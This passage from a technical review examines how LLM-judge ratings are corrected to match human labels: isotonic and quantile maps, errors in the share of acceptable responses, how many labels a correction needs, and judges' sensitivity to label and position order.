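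Matching the distribution doesn't ensure that the items rated 5 deserve a 5. Quantile matching uses only the shares of each rating, so shuffling the human ratings among the items would give the same map. If the judge's ratings in the example were unrelated to quality, the items mapped to 5 would have an average human rating of 3.6, the same as the rest. An isotonic map fitted to many labels would instead give every item about 3.6, which is uninformative but correct on average.

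The problem remains even when a judge is moderately good. If two sets of ratings have the same spread, the slope of the best linear prediction of one from the other equals their correlation. With a correlation of about 0.5, humans rate items that are two levels above average on the matched scale only about one level above average.

In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) recommends separately reporting the error in the mean, the error on individual items and the difference between the distributions. A correction that gives every item the human average gets the mean right but does badly on the other two measures.

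Using a single map also assumes that a rating means the same thing for every item. In BiGGen Bench, one of the five datasets, each item has its own scoring criteria. Every correction method did poorly there, even with all the labels. A harm scale that covers both threats and medical misinformation could have the same problem.

### The right mean and the wrong acceptance share

In their audit of workplace tasks, Lyu and Thompson tried to correct the judges' ratings. They fitted isotonic maps from judge ratings to worker ratings on four-fifths of the tasks, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every task had been in the test set. The average error fell to 0.003 points or less for all 32 configurations with nearly complete ratings, even for Claude Opus 4.7, whose ratings were originally 3.2 points too low.

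Even after correction, the ratings were weak predictors of how workers rated individual responses, explaining at most 8.5% of the variance. Some of the remaining variance is disagreement among workers, so this figure probably somewhat understates how well the judges track quality.

A correct mean also didn't give the correct share of acceptable responses (7 or more out of 9). These are the errors in that share, in percentage points:

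| Method | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings, cut at 7 | 24.0 | 58.1 |
| Ratings shifted to the right mean, cut at 7 | 11.2 | 35.2 |
| Isotonic map to the mean rating, cut at 7 | 10.7 | 39.6 |
| Isotonic map to the probability of acceptance | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Same probability for every response, no judge | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Suppose workers' ratings average 6.9 for responses with a certain judge score, and 60% of those responses get a 7 or more. The isotonic map gives all of them 6.9, so a cutoff of 7 counts none as acceptable. The workers' overall average was 6.97. The corrected ratings explained 8.5% of the variance in the workers' ratings, so their standard deviation was only about 0.57 points, compared with 1.94 for the workers. With so many corrected ratings close to 7, a small difference can move a large group of responses across the cutoff.

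Fitting the map directly to the threshold probability fixes this. The map then gives those responses a 60% chance of being acceptable, and averaging such probabilities over all responses gives the share that are acceptable. But the constant did just as well by using the share from the labelled tasks. The labelled and test tasks came from the same survey, so their shares were nearly equal. A judge might help if new responses were better or worse than the labelled ones, which this experiment didn't test.

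Lyu and Thompson also used the judges to improve the precision of estimates from a small labelled sample, but the gains were small at best. With 8.5% of the variance explained, a linear correction can reduce the standard deviation of the estimate by at most 4.3%, about the same as collecting 9% more labels.

### How many labels a correction needs

Flexible maps can fit more kinds of error, but each number they estimate adds noise. Wang and colleagues use a standard approximation, in which fitting *k* numbers to *n* labels raises the expected log loss by about *k* ÷ (2*n*). A flexible method should therefore overtake a simple one at about

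*n* = (extra numbers to fit) ÷ (2 × gap)

where the gap is how much lower the flexible method's log loss would be with unlimited labels. On the beauty reviews, Dirichlet calibration fits 30 numbers and CORDIAL's basic correction 5, and the estimated gap was 0.022. The formula gives about 570 labels. In the experiment, Dirichlet calibration first had a clear lead at 500 labels for beauty products and software, 1,000 for music and 2,000 for MOSEI.

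The formula's estimate of the crossover was within a factor of two on all four datasets. However, Wang and colleagues used large numbers of labels to estimate the gap, and a developer with only 50 labels couldn't do that, so the formula is more useful for explaining the crossover than for predicting it.

Morandi found a similar crossover when comparing a linear map with a flexible neural network. With 100 labels, the linear map matched the distribution better, and the two had similar errors on individual items. With 1,500 labels, the network's mean absolute error was 0.320, compared with 0.359 for the linear map. But Morandi had created an artificial judge by distorting GPT-4's scores with a curve that no straight line can fit, so the network was bound to do better once it had enough labels.

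For the simpler methods, a few hundred labels may be enough. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping at 200 labels gave about the same error as using all of them, and stopping at 100 made it about 2% worse. Rules for detecting when the error had stopped falling were less reliable than stopping at either fixed number.

Combining several judges can require more labels. Three judges using a five-level scale can produce 125 combinations of ratings, and a table with a separate correction for each would have few or no labels in many cells. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) found that simpler ways of combining judges often captured most of the useful information on real benchmarks. Full tables were worthwhile only when there were enough labels to fill the cells.

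All these counts hold only if the labels cover the levels that matter. If 1% of messages are critical, a random sample of 20 contains no critical message 82% of the time, and a sample of 100 contains none 37% of the time. CORDIAL would still give a probability that a message is critical, but only by extrapolating from errors at the lower levels.

### Reversing the order of the labels

A map corrects the ratings that a model gives under a particular prompt. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* tested how much those ratings depend on the order of the labels. Ten models rated 200 sentences from film reviews on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). They then rated the same sentences with the scale reversed, so that 1 meant very positive, and the researchers converted these answers back to the original scale.

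When the models always gave their most likely answer, reversing the scale changed from 8.5% of the ratings (GPT-5.4) to 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick). When they sampled their answers instead, repeating an identical prompt also changed some ratings, but reversing the scale changed significantly more for six of the ten models.

Two existing corrections that need no labels did not help when tested on Qwen3-8B. Contextual calibration raised the share of changed ratings by 3.3 percentage points. PriDe, which estimates and removes a model's preference for certain answer options, raised it by 0.7 points.

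The study did not test a map fitted on human labels, but an example shows how one could fail. Suppose a judge rates 100 responses 4, and 60 of them are acceptable, so the map converts a 4 to a 60% chance of being acceptable. After someone reverses the labels, 20 unacceptable responses move from 3 to 4. Now only 60 of the 120 responses rated 4 are acceptable, or 50%, but the map still gives 60%. If the changes went equally in both directions and affected acceptable and unacceptable responses alike, the map could stay accurate. The share of changed ratings alone therefore doesn't show whether a map still works.

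In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated the order of five score descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in every position. A judge with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. When rating summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma's preference would push ratings up when the highest score is listed last and down when the lowest score is last, so an offset fitted for one layout could worsen ratings in the other.

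Changing the order of the score descriptions also changed which candidate answer was rated highest for 15% to 41% of prompts, and applying an order-preserving map to the ratings cannot undo that. Averaging ratings over several random orders reduces the problem. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in correlation with human ratings that ten gave, and five gave about 85%.

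Replacing the judge can also shift the ratings, even with the same prompt. Sachdeva and Boudol compared 33 models on the hate speech questions and found that more capable ones tended to require stronger evidence before choosing a more hateful answer (correlation 0.52).
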